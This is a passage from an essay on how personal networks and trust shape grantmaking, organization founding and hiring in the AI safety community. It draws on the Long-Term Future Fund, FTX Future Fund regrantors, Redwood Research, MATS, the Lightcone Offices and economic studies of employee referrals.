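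Another critic thought that people without time to vet strangers should not be managing the fund, and suggested judging proposals without names attached. Habryka estimated that each unfamiliar applicant would take at least five and often ten extra hours of interviews, references and background reading. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He put the total at 250 to 500 hours, on top of the roughly 80 the round had already taken. This would have occupied two or three of the five members full-time for a month, and hardly anyone with a record of good judgement in the field was free to do it. The critic answered that a month of two people's time did not seem excessive when the fund was giving away nearly $1 million.

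The critic was right about the cost. Another reader used Habryka's estimate of the fund's administrative costs to calculate a rate of about $85 an hour. At that rate, the extra vetting would have cost between $21,000 and $43,000, or 2% to 5% of the money in the round. But the fund lacked people it trusted to do the vetting, and its members would naturally have looked for them among people they knew.

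Habryka also thought that the Long-Term Future Fund assessed its grants more thoroughly, per dollar, than almost any other funder in the field, but his figures do not obviously support this. If the 80 hours covered the whole board, the fund gave away more than $11,000 for every hour it spent. He guessed that GiveWell had about ten people assessing grants worth $20 million a year, which comes to roughly $1,000 an hour. This comparison leaves out the years that members had spent getting to know the field and the people in it. Habryka counted those years as part of the assessment, which is reasonable for applicants inside the field, but that knowledge is of little use for assessing anyone else.

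After the fund's next round, that August, he described how it handled conflicts of interest. A member with a possible conflict noted it in the spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that member should withdraw from voting. Any member could veto any grant. The fund had no firm definition of a conflict. CEA was drafting stricter rules on grants to members' own organizations, but those rules would not have covered most personal ties, such as sharing a house.

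Another reader noticed that most of the independent safety researchers funded in the two rounds had little or no presence online, and named several people whose LessWrong posts seemed to deserve support. Habryka answered that few such writers had applied, and that Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking. One of the writers the reader had named then said that he had applied once, without much effort, because he did not need the money at the time. He had given no references because he hardly knew anyone in the research community. Others in his position may never apply, and a fund cannot tell how many there are from its list of rejections.

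References could also count against an applicant. Habryka told ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, that he found its cause less important than others he funded. He also said that he'd had fairly bad experiences with some of its team and had heard similar concerns from others. ALLFED learned this only because it had publicly asked for feedback. Most rejected applicants would never learn that someone had spoken against them, so they could not reply.

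Several readers defended the fund. One found Habryka's explanations more informative than a typical GiveWell report, and warned that harsh comments would discourage anyone from writing so openly again. Funders who publish only a paragraph for each grant may depend on acquaintances just as much, but the published evidence wouldn't show it.

### What became of the grants

The argument for local knowledge is that friends find good projects that other funders miss. One reader of the April list judged that ordinary donors and large funders would not have found 20 of the 23 grants, worth $673,150, on their own. But private donors stepped in to pay for two of those 20, and another recipient, who was building a forecasting service for safety researchers, had already received money from two other funders.

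Sempere made the only systematic attempt to find out how the grants turned out. At least two years after the grants of November 2018 and April 2019, he searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for traces of what each grantee had done. He rated 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total. Six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, three had disappointed and three had failed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received $287,900.

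Of the 17 grants with a known outcome, 11 met or exceeded expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes failed, the share would be 11 of 23, a little under half. Sempere was somewhat disappointed, but thought the results might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He also had to infer what was expected of the grants, often from a short published explanation.

One of Sempere's two published examples shows the limits of such ratings. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this as better than expected, but noted that the real question was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which nobody had measured. The other example was Kocherga, whose team Habryka did not know. That grant went about as well as expected,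 largely by the organizer's own account, and the team did what it had said it would.

Sempere's most useful finding is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do did much better. Strangers can also show a record of past work, so this supports judging applicants more by what they have done than by who knows them. He points out that judging them this way also favours people who can afford to work unpaid first. But he did not compare grants to acquaintances with grants to strangers, and he had no similar figures for another funder.

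Sempere was himself fairly close to this network. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, had suggested the project to him. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done the same exercise.

### A hundred people with budgets

Beckstead went on to run the FTX Future Fund, which the FTX exchange and its founders financed. It launched in February 2022 with far more money than the Long-Term Future Fund had ever had, and it tested several ways of giving grants. One was to appoint regrantors, people outside the fund who each got a budget to grant at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund argued that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities. It wanted regrantors who would use their own contacts to find projects its staff would miss, and it tended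 to prefer those who did not already have easy access to money.

The fund began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months, with individual budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor found the grantee, judged the project and sent in a recommendation. Staff then screened it, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and typically approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the size and quality of their grants. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later gave money to projects they had started, so grants were judged partly by the staff's own taste.

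At the same time the fund held an open call. It advertised widely, gave people three weeks to apply and received more than 1,700 applications. Its staff also made grants to projects they had come across themselves. By the middle of June 2022 the three routes had produced these results:

| Route | Grants | Total | Average grant | Grants under $50,000 | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 110 | 60 |
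| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 6 | 15 |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 3 | 1 |

Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 grants for work on AI. Most of their grants were small, but 11 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for about $23 million of their $31 million. The case for trusting a regrantor is much weaker for those 11. Under the earlier checking rule, a $2,000 check that catches 80% of cheats is worth making on a $20,000 grant only if more than one grantee in eight would cheat. On a $2 million grant, about the average of the 11, the check is worth making if more than one in 800 would.

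The fund's staff thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour of their time as the open call. The open call had gone somewhat worse than they expected, though they still considered it a reasonable use of time and money. They had expected a good return on the time they spent on their own grants, and said they got one. They decided to continue with the regrantors and planned no further open call for the next few months.

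This is the closest thing to a direct test of personal networks against open applications, but it is a weak one. A reader asked whether the estimate included regrantors' time. If it did not, some of the saving came from shifting work from staff to regrantors. A hundred regrantors who each spent 20 hours would have spent 2,000 hours in total. But the estimate probably also left out applicants' time, which would make the open call look worse. At five hours each, 1,700 applicants would have spent 8,500 hours, and about 96% of them got nothing.

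The 72-hour figure is also hard to interpret, because it counts only from when a regrantor sent in a recommendation, after the search, the conversations and the decision to recommend. The total time between a grantee's first conversation with a regrantor and receiving the money is unknown. The figure does show that the fund could approve a grant within days when it left the judgement of quality to someone else.

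Three weeks also gave outsiders little time to apply. One reader doubted that people with full-time jobs and no close ties to EA could work out a fundable project so quickly. Another, who followed FTX's founder on Twitter and was already applying for a different fellowship, found out about the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. Insiders were more likely to hear early and have a plan ready. Disappointing results from such a pool are therefore weak evidence of what strangers could have done with more notice.

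Without an open call, an outsider had to reach a regrantor, but the FTX Future Fund did not publish regrantors' names. Readers disagreed about whether it should. Some feared that a public list would bury regrantors in requests and teach applicants to write what a particular regrantor wanted to read. One said he would probably refuse to be a public grantmaker, because he would suspect everyone he met of wanting money. He also acknowledged that secrecy could hide favouritism, which the open call had previously balanced. Another reader advised people who wanted to train as safety researchers to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which critics had called too closed to strangers three years earlier, because it had more capacity to assess them than many regrantors did.

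Besides the regrantors, the fund had recruited more than 60 people who could propose grants on a short form but had no budgets of their own. It had assigned people to the two groups partly at random, so a later comparison might have shown whether discretion over money led to better grants than advice alone. The fund planned to review the quality of the regrants systematically after the trial ended in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November, before the fund had published a review.

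## Starting organizations among friends

A new research charity needs an idea, people to run it, money, a legal entity, somewhere to work and its first staff. Founders in early AI safety could turn to friends for help with all of these. This saved much more time on some steps than on others. A costly shared office in Berkeley seems to have produced few new projects.

### Ideas and partners

The founders of Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit that does technical safety research, were already working together when they started it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe how Shlegeris and several others gave up an earlier joint project in mid-2021 and turned to experiments on AI models. There were about six of them at first. People who have worked together already know who is reliable and who is good at what, which strangers may need months to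 find out.

A ready-made team can still choose the wrong project. Redwood first tried to build a filter that would stop a language model from ever describing someone getting hurt when it continued a story. Researchers elsewhere had spent almost a decade on similar defences for image-recognition systems, with little success, and few people at Redwood had much experience in machine learning research. Their filter was only somewhat more robust than one built with standard methods. Shlegeris now thinks they should have expected to do badly at first and started with a project that took a month.

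A more successful idea came out of a conversation with a funder. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy suggested spending the last 20 minutes of a meeting on what Redwood would do if it had to align powerful AI systems straight away. Ryan Greenblatt, by then on Redwood's staff, worked on the question for weeks. His work grew into AI control, the study of how to prevent an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Two or three people then finished the first paper in about four months. An equally able outsider would probably not have been in that meeting. But the follow-up paper took Redwood 16 or 17 months, so knowing each other well cannot be the only reason the first one went quickly.

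Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) alone. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He left at the end of January 2021 and announced a few months later that he was working at ARC full-time. His reputation presumably made up for much of what a partner's contacts would have provided. Christiano also advised Redwood and sat on its board, and ARC later housed the team that became METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Three of the field's new organizations could therefore draw on his contacts and judgement.

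### The first money

Redwood's first grant from Open Philanthropy, in 2021, was for $10 million. Redwood had hardly any record as an organization, so the funder had to rely largely on its knowledge of the founders, whom it knew well. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, sat on Redwood's board with Christiano and Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas. As a board member, Karnofsky could learn things he would not have found in any application, but he also had a reason to think well of the organization he was helping to govern.

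Karnofsky still criticized Redwood when its researchers made their first results sound better than they were. Several people complained, and Shlegeris found Karnofsky's comments the most helpful. Redwood apologized and published a more cautious account. Shlegeris attributes the exaggeration to pressure to look competent while Redwood was competing for staff with the newly founded Anthropic.

Candour between friends worked in this case, but it came after Redwood had spent months on the project. An outside specialist might have warned the team at the start. A $2,000 review would have been worth buying if it had a 1-in-500 chance of preventing $1 million of misdirected work.

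MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, started much smaller. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) mentions that its founders were full-time students at Stanford. They worked within a group of faculty and students that had launched in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for students to spend two months doing alignment research under a mentor. It then recommended just over $1 million for the second cohort.

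MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations that add up to about $20.9 million for 2025. About 96% came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. MATS has grown a hundredfold and still depends on one source of money. But its funder gave a small sum first and could see what it achieved before giving more. This was a safer way to back young founders than giving Redwood $10 million.

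These founders' accounts don't date both the idea and the first funding, so it is impossible to tell whether they raised money faster than strangers would have. Marius Hobbhahn's account comes closest. He joined MATS in early 2023, decided there that nobody was testing AI models for the kind of deception that worried him most, and had Apollo Research running before the end of the year.

### Borrowing a charity

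Setting up a tax-exempt charity in the United States usually takes months. A project can avoid most of the wait by finding a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that takes it in. The project can then pay salaries before it becomes a legal entity. Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that now sponsors AI safety teams, explains that the sponsor receives and holds the project's money, provides contracts, files the tax returns and makes sure the money goes to a charitable purpose.

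MATS worked this way until 2024. Its early grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. METR began as a team inside ARC. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind (Filan 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). Going by the dates in METR's *Updates*, her team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC and became a separate non-profit 11 weeks later, on 4 December. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

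Apollo launched with sponsorship from Rethink Priorities, a research charity with a department for sponsoring new projects. In the charity's *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says the arrangement let Apollo launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". This is plausible, since a new team would otherwise have had to arrange its own payroll, accounts and visas, but it is a customer's testimonial in an advertisement and gives no figures.

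Sponsors typically charge 6% to 10% of a project's income, or $12,000 to $20,000 on a grant the size of MATS's first. They also want a say in the project's spending, hiring and travel, because they are legally responsible for it and a lawsuit over one project could harm all the others they sponsor.

Fiscal sponsorship is widely used outside AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported on a survey of 100 American fiscal sponsors that together represented more than 12,000 projects. Knowing people may have helped safety researchers find a sponsor that understood their work, but sponsorship itself, which strangers can also buy, accounted for most of the time they saved at this step.

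### The first recruits

In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week course in machine learning. Barnes was one of the students. Greenblatt had agreed to write some of the teaching material and help in class, and he stayed on at Redwood, where he is now chief scientist. He and Redwood's staff had seen how each other worked before he joined.

MATS found one of its leaders in much the same way. Ryan Kidd, a physics doctoral student from Queensland, took part in the pilot programme and sent one of the organizers a document explaining how he would improve it. The organizers invited him to join them, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute and another research group had turned him down. Hobbhahn met Apollo's first members while he was at MATS, and says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it.

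None of these recruits needed years of friendship first. Habryka had expected able outsiders to need years to earn the community's trust, but a course that put people to work together could build much of that trust in a few months. Somebody still had to choose which strangers to admit to the course.

### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 to give people in the field a place to meet every day. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) estimates that 500 to 600 people used them, including guests and people who came only for parties. More than 100 had roughly permanent access. Three organizations had their main office there: FAR, which does technical safety research; AI Impacts, a forecasting group; and Encultured, a start-up.

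The monthly costs were about $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, a total of $110,000, or about $1,100 for each person with permanent access. Lightcone's staff also put in time worth perhaps $75,000 a year.

The team had the office running within three weeks by renting from WeWork, which lets furnished offices at short notice. An ordinary lease would have taken longer and committed the team for a year or two. The team then spent about a year deciding where to move, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. People in the field often praised moving fast but seldom estimated what it cost. Habryka and Pace say the rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, which would put the cost of speed and flexibility at about $23,000 a month.

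Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Habryka, described how the team decided whom to invite. It invited people whose work it respected, and people and organizations in good standing in the wider movement, such as those with major funding or widely read research. It kept out anyone it thought had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and anyone it expected many others to find repellent or frightening. In the last year, Pace had based many of his choices mainly on standing in the movement, and he had come to doubt that it was a good guide to ethics or ability.

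In January 2023 Pace told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka wanted to close them mainly because he had lost confidence in the movement they served. The collapse of FTX had deepened his doubts, and he also thought that people who worried about AI had helped found OpenAI and Anthropic and had sped up the technology they feared. Pace also had practical reasons. Running a second site took much of his time, and it is hard to experiment with an office once people depend on having a desk there.

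Explaining the closure, Pace wrote that he thought few new projects had come from collaborations in the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. He believed most members had done little to invest in one another, with a few exceptions such as a series of mathematics talks and some teams working on shard theory, an account of how AI systems might come to have values. He suspected this was partly because the offices did not cover other parts of people's lives, such as their social life.

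If he is right, working near each other is not enough to make people start organizations together. The diamond merchants in Brooklyn had much more in common than a neighbourhood. Two researchers who eat lunch at neighbouring tables may come to like each other's ideas, but they learn much less about how the other would behave when money runs short, which is what a future co-founder most needs to know. They learn that through shared history, which takes time to build even if a donor pays for the lunches.

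This is only Pace's impression, which he wrote quickly and without counting projects. A year and a half is also a short time to meet a partner, agree on an idea and start something. Lightcone had mostly invited people who already had funding and an organization, so many members had little reason to found another. Pace became more hopeful after interviewing the heads of the three organizations and 13 other members, because they told him of benefits he had not known about.

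Lightcone had more visible success with a shorter event. Around New Year 2022 it held a workshop in Berkeley called Icecone, which brought Kidd over from Australia. He met Karnofsky, Cotra, Shlegeris and many future colleagues there. He counts the workshop among the most important influences on his career because it helped him expand MATS. It introduced newcomers to people with money and experience, whereas most members of the offices probably knew such people already. Pace came to prefer short workshops. He thought four days of thinking alongside the MATS students would have been a better way to choose whom to support than giving them all desks for two and a half months.

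### A hotel with a mortgage

In early November 2022, while the offices were still open, Lightcone completed its purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel with about 40 rooms. The donor Jaan Tallinn lent about $16.5 million for the purchase and another $3.5 million for the renovation. A bank would probably have wanted more evidence that a small non-profit could repay that much.

In *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a LessWrong reader reported that county records linked the purchase to a little-known Singapore holding company, and asked why Lightcone had not used a more ordinary lender. Nobody replied. Tallinn had made the loan through that company. The terms gave it a claim on the building and its rents if Lightcone failed to pay, so he was not relying on goodwill alone.

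The hotel is now Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference campus. It mostly hosts events, and only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, work there permanently. Lightcone charges for most of what it provides. Paying guests don't have to wonder whether Lightcone still approves of them, and its team has found that charging makes relations with users much less "weird and sycophantic". The team now prefers to charge wherever it can, even if this means some worthwhile arrangements fall through.

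### Too few founders

McAleese's list shows a burst of new technical groups in 2021 and 2022, as we would expect if friends can start organizations so easily. Yet some of the people who know the field best think it has produced too few founders.

In 2025 one of the people who had built up MATS argued that AI safety gives the most status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who start and run things. Applications to MATS from aspiring researchers were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of people working in safety research was growing only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would be about six times larger after eight years, and he wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger. He also blamed grantmakers for sometimes deliberately holding back young organizations because they feared that fast growth would lower the field's standards. He acknowledged that he had a stake in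 the matter and less evidence than he would have liked.

His point about status fits what some founders have done. In April 2024, for example, Barnes handed over the role of executive director at METR and became head of research. But this may simply be a sensible division of labour, and a founder's preference for research doesn't prove that the culture discouraged anyone else from founding an organization.

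*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the view of a funder on the Coefficient Giving team that pays for courses, student groups, conferences and other ways of bringing people into the field. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The essay argues that many recent recruits to the larger safety organizations could found or help lead such projects, and would do more good that way, because persuading one equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles a person's own contribution. It also advertises for a chief executive for Constellation, a Berkeley centre where many safety groups work, a sign that even well-established institutions were short of leaders.

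The team's best evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on severe global risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%. But the team had found some of the respondents through those same programmes, and people may overrate a funder's projects when the funder is asking. The survey supports the claim that such programmes change careers, but it includes no comparison with what the same people would have achieved as researchers.

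Shlegeris, whom the essay quotes, did not know how many of the recruits were able to found something, but he thought those who were should seriously consider it. He judged MATS to be at least competitive with Redwood as a way to get more safety research done, and said that anyone who had advised against working on MATS in its early days had turned out to be badly wrong. One reader expected that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another had met dozens of people with experience in other good causes who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI whether or not it suited them.

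A shortage of founders would weaken the case for using personal trust to start organizations, because quick funding decisions are of little use if too few people ask for money. The essay's standard may discourage some of them, since it expresses most confidence in projects run by "thoughtful, high-context individuals", and people outside the circle lack that context. On the other hand, MATS, the example both arguments rely on, began with a few students and a modest grant, and has since given many outsiders that context.

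It is much harder to find out how many others tried and failed. The founders who tell their stories are those who succeeded, and the essay's author hand-picked them. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile of the charity, gives some rare figures on the others. From July 2022, the charity's sponsorship department received 71 expressions of interest and supported 12 projects. At least 59 enquiries therefore led to nothing there, and the people who made them may have found another sponsor, joined somebody else's project or given up. Successful founders' accounts have gaps too. When Shlegeris describes how Redwood began, he refers to the abandoned project before it as "that other thing".

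## Hiring people whom colleagues already know

Founders can usually fill their first few jobs with people they have worked with. To grow further, they must ask those people for more names or start reading applications from strangers. The researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that his reaction to a stranger's application was "Well, now I have to vet you."

The benefit Altair described was saving his own time. Economists have also studied whether employers who hire this way get better staff, and their studies of trucking firms and supermarkets are far more careful than any in AI safety. The practice is common. In a large household survey, between 25% and 40% of people in most European countries had heard about their current job through informal contacts.

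### What a referral adds to a CV

A CV lists what someone has done but leaves out most of how they did it. A former colleague knows whether the candidate finishes dull work, owns up to mistakes and stays civil when a deadline slips. The colleague can also tell the candidate what the job is like, so someone who would hate it doesn't apply.

A recommendation is most useful to an employer who knows the recommender. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied economics PhD admissions between 2013 and 2019. Referees who wrote several letters had more influence than those who wrote only one, and their judgements were more informative. Presumably anyone who has read ten letters from the same professor knows how much praise she gives an average student. Applicants who have never met a professor whose letters are familiar start at a disadvantage,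 however able they are.

Employers in AI safety reason similarly. One adviser told junior researchers that senior staff can supervise only a few beginners, so technical organizations look for people who need little supervision. The adviser thought the best evidence that a candidate needs little supervision comes from a colleague with sound judgement who has worked with them directly.

A referral can mislead when the referrer knows the candidate mainly socially or has a stake in the outcome. A researcher who recommends a housemate, for example, may well want the housemate to find a job and stay in Berkeley. Even an honest referrer compares the candidate with only a handful of other people, so the employer doesn't learn how the candidate compares with the hundreds who would have answered an advertisement.

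### Evidence from other employers

Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, studied the personnel records of nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely than others to get a job offer and to accept it, although their skills were similar. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures. But they had fewer accidents as truck drivers, produced more patents in the high-tech firms and were less likely to quit. In call centres and trucking, where the researchers could calculate the profit from each worker, referred workers earned their employers more, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

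On this evidence, referrals do little to find people who are better at routine work. They may help more when a job depends on a quality that is hard to see in an interview, such as careful driving or inventiveness. The patent result is the most relevant to AI safety, since research is more like invention than call-centre work. But a large firm's thousands of employees can suggest people from many more circles than a charity's ten staff can.

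Referrals at the nine firms were not random, so referred workers may have differed from the rest in ways the records didn't show. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by introducing referral programmes in randomly chosen stores of a grocery chain. The programmes increased referrals only modestly but reduced staff turnover by 15%. Referred workers did stay longer than others, but most of the improvement came from workers whom nobody had referred, who stayed longer in stores with a programme than in stores without one. The best-supported explanation was that employees value being involved in hiring. An employer could also involve them by asking them to mark applicants' tests. Larger bonuses produced more referrals, but of lower quality, as one would expect when referrers have something to gain.

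It is also unclear how long the advantage lasts. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, describes a study of a large European city in which the gap in turnover shrank as workers spent longer in their jobs, and a study of a large American financial institution in which it did not. If the gap does shrink, a likely reason is that employers gradually learn about everyone they hire, so what the referrer knew at the start matters less.

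People also tend to refer people like themselves. The sociologists Roberto Fernandez and Lourdes Sosa studied a call centre where women held most of the jobs. Employees tended to refer applicants of their own sex, which helped to keep the workforce mostly female and didn't require anyone there to prefer women. Similarly, a safety organization whose staff met through LessWrong and EA student groups will mostly hear about others from those communities, even if its managers would gladly hire someone else.

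### Work tests and trials

Many organizations in and around EA therefore advertise jobs openly and test the applicants. A typical round has several interviews and a work test, which is a timed and often paid sample of the job's tasks. Some add a trial that lasts a day or even a week. One established organization flew its two finalists to its office to work alongside the staff for a week.

Employers had reason to take this much trouble. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, the median leader of an EA organization said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior recruit, and millions to keep a senior one. Leaders may overrate people they chose themselves, and they didn't actually have to pay these sums. Even so, testing is cheap by comparison. Paying 20 candidates $50 an hour to take a seven-hour test would cost $7,000, though someone would also have to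 mark the answers.

Candidates bear more of the burden, because most of them get nothing lasting in return. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, a professional with 15 years' experience, who had already done about four work tests, said that a seven-hour test had made them much less keen to apply for a job they were excited about. Another job seeker made 15 applications, sat through seven interviews and did 14 hours of work tests, but received no offer or feedback. Long tests select partly for people with free evenings, so a parent with a full-time job may do worse than a recent graduate for reasons unrelated to the role.

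An open hiring round can also help rejected applicants by giving them someone who can vouch for them. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's online team*, a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism describes what happened to some of the applicants he turned down. One received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to build up their skills after he endorsed them based on what he had learned during the hiring process. Another left their job to work independently on something similar, with a grant he had recommended.

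### Courses as long interviews

A training programme gives an employer much more time to watch a newcomer than a work test of a few hours. MATS fellows spend about three months on a research project with a mentor, who sees how they handle failed experiments and criticism, which a short test can barely show. In the summer of 2026, mentors came from organizations including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, and some fellows could continue for another six months or more, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. For the summer of 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and travel costs, so people without savings can afford to take part.

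When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents chose to reply, and successful fellows were probably more likely to do so. Still, the answers fit the idea that MATS gives newcomers the references and contacts that insiders already have. MATS also reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in the field. The founder of one young safety organization once hoped that half of MATS fellows would find jobs immediately after the programme, which is a stricter standard because it leaves no time to search.

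The hard part is now getting in. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, its first open round, and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold over roughly the same three years.

### How MATS chose 126 people from 2,203

The summer 2026 round is unusually well documented. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures:

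| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

If MATS had spent Habryka's minimum of five extra hours on each stranger, it would have needed about 11,000 hours, more than five years of one person's working time. Instead, a language model did the early reading, screening out applicants who clearly fell short and scoring the rest against set criteria. In the largest track, experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the combined score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research in a distant field counted for 60% as much as directly relevant research, so an outsider with a strong record lost some credit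 but could still get through.

The mentors then chose among the remaining applicants. Many mentors used a test of research taste, the ability to tell promising questions from poor ones. About 394 people took it, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, and one possible result was "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools. Such misuse is a growing weakness of any test that candidates take at home. Someone who has worked beside a candidate for three months can be much surer that the work is the candidate's own.

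MATS also checked how well its selection methods in earlier rounds had predicted participants' performance. Its overview, MATS (2026), found that a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the round. The rest came from things the applications did not capture, or from inconsistency among the mentors.

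These figures understate the tests' value because mentors rated only people MATS had admitted. Candidates who did poorly on the coding test usually got in because they were unusually strong in other areas, which would raise their later ratings and hide the test's value. The test may still have kept out people who would have struggled, but MATS could find out only by admitting some of the people it would otherwise reject.

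References had a similar record. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that, between a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked and one they didn't, references alone favoured the ranked applicant about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The most useful references came from people at AI safety organizations.

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested whether such references also predicted good work, using data on 86 fellows from an earlier round. The 32 with a referee at a safety organization received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 received 7.31. Among the 59 fellows for whom MATS also had central review scores, those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings, both alone and with the type of reference added.

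This is the closest the field has come to directly testing whether insiders' recommendations find better researchers, and the results give little support to the idea that they do. But the test was small and recorded only where a referee worked, so a careful letter from someone who had supervised the applicant for a year counted the same as a friendly note. The review scores also reflected applicants' motivation to work on AI safety, so they may already have included much of what a reference would add. MATS nevertheless recommends showing this type of reference more prominently to its reviewers. Its own results give little reason to do so, and the change would probably disadvantage applicants who know nobody in the field.

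### Too few good people, or too few to judge them

In 2019 many people in EA complained that they could not find work in it, including one who had written a post called *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. Toon Alfrink (2019) argued in reply, in *EA is vetting-constrained*, that the movement had billions of dollars, plenty of talented people and at least 10 to 20 young organizations that wanted to employ them. He thought it mainly lacked people to vet those organizations. He first published his post anonymously because he worried that criticizing funders might harm projects he was involved in.

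Alfrink gave two examples. One grantmaker told a start-up that it relied more on "the strength and quality of references" because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the start-up's work. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. If Alfrink was right, some of the field's reliance on personal connections came from understaffing, and more assessors would reduce it.

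Grantmakers who replied mostly disagreed with him. The manager of an EA fund for movement-building projects said it had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. She was reasonably confident that about half were not good enough. A year later the fund still received only about a dozen applications per round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy said that the easy choices were gone, and that many of the remaining projects needed a clearer plan, advice or a team as well as money. Someone else thought senior experts' time was the scarcest resource. Another reader objected that venture capitalists back new companies without being leading experts in their fields.

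That discussion was about projects throughout EA. A few years later, the founder of a new AI safety organization made a similar case about jobs. The founder thought the organization's applicants could have staffed a handful of other organizations. The founder guessed that the field had twice as many suitable people as places for them, counting those who could contribute within a month of starting, and 20 times as many, counting those who could contribute within six months if they had a good mentor. The founder admitted having no solid method for this estimate and, having just started an organization, an obvious bias towards thinking the field needed more of them. But the founder had read the applications, and so knew more about the rejected candidates than outsiders did.

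The usual objection to better vetting was that the field had too few people able to supervise newcomers, so better vetting would only produce a longer list of good people with nobody to work for. The 2026 MATS round partly supports this. Mentors ranked 189 applicants who had passed every check, but MATS made only 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. However, plenty of people were willing to supervise. MATS accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, and it had to judge which of them would do it well. Now that language models can do the first reading of applications cheaply, choosing supervisors may be the harder vetting problem.

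### What rejected applicants say

For *Thank You For Your Time* (2024), Julia Michaels surveyed 91 people looking for work in EA and interviewed 19 of them. Of the 84 who described their feelings about the search, 75 expressed negative ones such as stress, frustration or hopelessness. Several interviewees called hiring a "black box" even when the employer had published every step. Michaels concluded that there were two procedures, the one on the website and an unstated one that employers used to make their decisions.

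Many interviewees believed that connections mattered more than work tests. One said that every job they'd had came from knowing the right person. Several got more interviews after they shifted their focus from applications to contacting people. In the survey, only 7 people mentioned the lack of a professional network as a barrier, compared with 19 who needed to change fields and 13 who mentioned competition. Yet 60 wanted help with networking, more than wanted anything else on offer. Perhaps they saw contacts as the part of the problem they could do something about.

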